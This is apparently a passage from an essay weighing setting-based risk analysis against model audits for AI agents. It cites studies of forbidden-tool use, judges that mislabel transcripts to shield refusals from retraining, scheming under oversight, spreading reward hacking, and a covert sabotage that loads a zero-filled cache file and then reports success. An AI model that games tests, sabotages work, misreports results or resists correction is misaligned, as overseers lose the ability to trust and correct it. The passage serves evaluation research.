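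Another comparison in the study avoids this problem because it kept the pressure the same and changed only the forbidden tool's name. For example, a tool with a name about forcing a privilege escalation got a name about enabling direct log access, but its function and the warning the agent received about it stayed the same. OpenAI's o4-mini used such tools in 15.8% of scenarios when the names sounded harmful and 59.3% when they sounded harmless. In Norman's terms, the researchers changed the signifier but not the affordance. A list of what the tools do would be identical for both conditions, so an analyst would also have to record the tools' names.

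### What a label is for

Lynch and colleagues found that one sentence in a prompt had an even larger effect. AI companies often use one model to judge transcripts of another's behaviour, and may use the labels to help train later models. The researchers chose 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help run mass surveillance. They asked other models to label each transcript as compliant or non-compliant with the instruction, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

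In the standard prompt, the researchers told the judge that the company would use "non-compliant" transcripts to discourage similar behaviour in future models, so an honest label would help to train away the refusal. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the researchers reversed the sentence, so that the company would discourage whatever the judge labelled "compliant", its error rate fell to 16.7%. The error rate for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

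The judge could give the same two answers in both conditions, so a list of its possible actions would not have changed. An analyst who recorded the effects of each action, as Şahin and colleagues do, would at least have seen that a label could influence the training of future models. But the sentence had much less effect on other companies' models. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.5 mislabelled 11.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%. This doesn't show that they are better judges in general, because the researchers had selected transcripts about issues that Claude models often treat as morally important.

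Another test added a harmless action by letting judges formally decline to give a label. With this option, Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4% and Sonnet 4.6's from 82.2% to 26.7%. Most of the remaining answers were refusals, and none of the Claude judges gave the correct label. A company that added this option would get fewer false labels but still wouldn't get the answer to its question.

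### Adding oversight and removing tools

Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, in *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, studied when agents secretly pursue goals of their own. They divided the possible causes into factors belonging to the agent, which were the model, its prompt and its tools, and factors in the environment, such as the stakes and the amount of oversight. (An affordance analyst would put the tools in the setting.)

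According to Elstner's summary of the results, removing a single tool could reduce the rate of scheming from 59% to 7%, while increasing oversight sometimes raised it by up to 25%. An affordance analyst would hope for the first result, although the remaining 7% means that the agents still had some other way to scheme. For the second, someone reasoning from the setting alone would probably have predicted a fall, since oversight makes it harder to get away with scheming, and only an experiment with the model could reveal the mistake.

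The table puts some of these results side by side.

| Kept the same | Changed | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | The model | 0.8% | 62.8% |
| *PropensityBench* scenarios, full pressure | The model | 10.5% | 79.0% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | The forbidden tool's name | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview as a judge | The stated use of a label | 16.7% | 85.6% |
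| Agents in the scheming study | Whether they had one particular tool | 7% | 59% |

Both kinds of change can alter the rate by tens of percentage points. Each range depends on which models or settings the researchers chose, so we can't conclude that the model and the setting matter equally. Without Gemini 3.8 Flash and other poor performers in Gray Swan's test, the choice of model would seem much less important. The mislabelling results also suggest that the effects of model and setting don't simply add together. The sentence that made such a difference to Claude models could have lowered an error rate of 1.1% by at most 1.1 percentage points.

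### A product of four chances

A simple formula helps to explain which part of the risk each method can estimate:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{possible}) \times P(\text{noticed} \mid \text{possible}) \times P(\text{attempted} \mid \text{noticed}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{attempted})$$

This extends the earlier formula for deliberate actions to include uncertainty about whether the action is possible. It counts only attempts that do harm and, like the earlier formula, leaves out accidents.

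Suppose an agent works in a folder that contains a password to the payroll system. In this invented example, the password certainly works, the agent notices it in half of its tasks, a cautious model that has noticed it tries it 2% of the time, and one attempt in ten does harm. The chance of harm per task is

$$1 \times 0.5 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. A reckless model that tries the password 40% of the time has a chance of 2%. Over 10,000 tasks, the company should expect about ten harmful incidents with the cautious model and 200 with the reckless one. Deleting the password reduces both figures to zero. But as long as it is there, an inventory contains the same entry for both models, and the company can't use it to choose between them.

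The first factor can also be between 0 and 1. If the company thinks it has deleted every copy of the password but there is a 10% chance that it missed one, the reckless model still has a 0.2% chance of doing harm. That is twice the risk of the cautious model with the password in plain view. Anthropic was in a similar position when it believed that its test machines had no internet access.

Tests measure different parts of the product, so their results aren't directly comparable. *PropensityBench* told the agent about the forbidden tool, which set the first two factors to 1, so it mostly measured the third. Gray Swan's agents had to find their own ways to cheat, so a low score could mean that a model rarely notices loopholes. That seems unlikely for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, but it could make a weaker model look more honest than it is.

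Evaluators can separate the factors by planting a shortcut that lets the model cheat. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, adds one to each of a set of command-line tasks, so the evaluator knows that cheating is possible and can detect it automatically, without relying on a person or another model. Efroni also varies how much the prompt reveals about the shortcut, partly to test whether a warning can prevent cheating by a method it doesn't mention. An affordance analyst could supply shortcuts for such tests from the settings where a company plans to use its agents.

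The four factors don't divide neatly between the two methods. A model that is good at hacking makes more actions possible, and a reassuring tool name makes an attempt more likely. An analyst will nearly always need to run the model to quantify any factor except the first.

### What model audits miss

A test may underestimate what a model does because it gives the model too few resources. When Lynch and colleagues limited Opus 4.8's output to 10,000 tokens, it often ran out before giving a label, and they measured an error rate of 50.0%. With 32,000 tokens, the rate was 74.4%. The error rate seemed to be a property of the model, but it depended on a resource that the testers controlled.

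Cheating causes the opposite error, since a model that found the answer somewhere appears to have solved the problem. AISI reads its transcripts by hand to guard against this, but says that cheating significantly affected METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models improve, they may get better at cheating without leaving signs a reviewer would recognise.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as a research agent that had objected to an experiment its team planned to run. The model secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 runs it said the situation might be a test, and it sabotaged the experiment in seven of those, compared with four of the other eight. With so few runs, the difference between 58% and 50% is very weak evidence that suspicion changed the model's behaviour, and a model may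 suspect a test without mentioning it.

Audits can also miss situations that nobody thought to test. Anthropic admits that before the summer 2026 incidents it had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the exercise's scope. It has since added one. Auditors, like affordance analysts, have to imagine such scenarios, and both find this much easier after one has happened.

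Even a thorough audit of one model can miss harms that arise between components. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use "cascade" to mean that one component's output changes what the next one does. In their hypothetical example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental health chatbot, and a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late. An outside service classifies the case as a crisis, so the language model receives a crisis plan along with the message. The model writes a suitable reply, but a moment of stress has led to a formal report.

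An audit of the language model would find nothing wrong, because the model responded sensibly to its input. An audit of the whole chatbot might detect the overreaction but not its source. Neumann and Singh point out that different organisations often control the components, so no one may be able to see them all. They want audits of whole systems to complement audits of models. Their paper illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. An inventory of the chatbot's tools could also miss the problem, because "look up recent messages" and "file a report" both sound harmless. Someone would have to trace a particular message through the system to find it.

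Harm can also spread between agents that use the same model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated afterwards.

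The usual audit tests one agent at a time, so it would miss most of the spread of cheating between agents. Vaid found that 33% of agents cheated in the first round, with an empty record, when the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. If five such agents started at once and acted independently, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one cheated ($1 - 0.67^5$), and the rest could copy it in the next round. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also carried over to new tasks. On a different problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

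An affordance analyst might have noticed that a shared record lets agents copy one another. To limit this, a company could hide rejected work from the rest of the team without changing the model. But the analyst would have had no reason to expect a figure as high as 94%.

Finally, test results are a poor guide to how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of sessions, or about 170. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert. These rates combine all four factors, for whichever models and settings people were using. They are far below the highest rates in the table above, partly because test designers look for situations in which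 models misbehave.

### What inspecting a model's internals has added

Auditors would have less need to look inside a model if they could trust its self-reports. In *PropensityBench*, models stated more than 99% of the time that they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool, but many then used it under pressure. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more helpful, since they often cheated without mentioning it there. Anthropic also found that some of its training runs accidentally rewarded or penalised models for the content of their written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

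Examining a model's internal activity has so far given hints about why the model acted, which no list of connections could provide. Besides the weak evidence about Mythos 5 described earlier, Anthropic's tools also weakly suggested that the research prototype in the summer 2026 incidents had rationalised the evidence so that it could carry on with its task. Knowing why a model acted matters when choosing a remedy, because clearer instructions may help a model that is confused but not one that is making excuses.

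But this explanation came after the event, and Anthropic reached much the same conclusion by replaying the transcripts with small changes. Inspecting a model's internals would show foresight if researchers used it to identify a harmful tendency before the model showed it in use. Inspection also can't reveal facts about the model's surroundings, such as a password that someone left in a folder.

### How each side could answer the other

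People who prefer to start with the setting can argue that audits soon go out of date. Gray Swan has published reports on 78 models, and three of the newest appeared within two days of each other in November 2026. A company that has removed access to a password its models don't need is safer with all of them, including models that don't exist yet. The company can't learn much about next month's model from an audit of this month's, and it can't use a rate averaged over 25 scenarios to decide which of its own tools to restrict.

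Auditors can answer that an email assistant has to send emails and a coding agent has to change code, so much of the danger lies in actions that can't be removed without defeating the agent's purpose. For those actions, knowing that one model cheats in 0.8% of runs and another in 62.8% is more useful than a longer list of what the agents can do. Auditors can add that an agent's setting can affect its behaviour in surprising ways that people only discover by running the model. For example, a reassuring tool name or an extra layer of oversight can make an agent behave worse.

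The first group could accept this and still object that testers find only what they test for. In Gemini's sabotage, for example, the model found that the training program would load a file from a cache without checking where it came from. It put a file full of zeros in the cache, so the experiment ran normally but did nothing, and then reported success. An engineer reviewing the program could have found the missing check before any agent had access, and adding it would have blocked this method for every model.

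But the engineer could not have predicted which model would use it. Lynch and colleagues ran the same scenario with 11 other models, and only Kimi K2.6 did anything covert, in one of its 20 runs. Gemini also had other ways to sabotage the work, such as rewriting the training code and making up the expected results. The research agent needed to edit code to do its job, so the company would have had to choose between a less useful agent, a person checking every change, and a different model.
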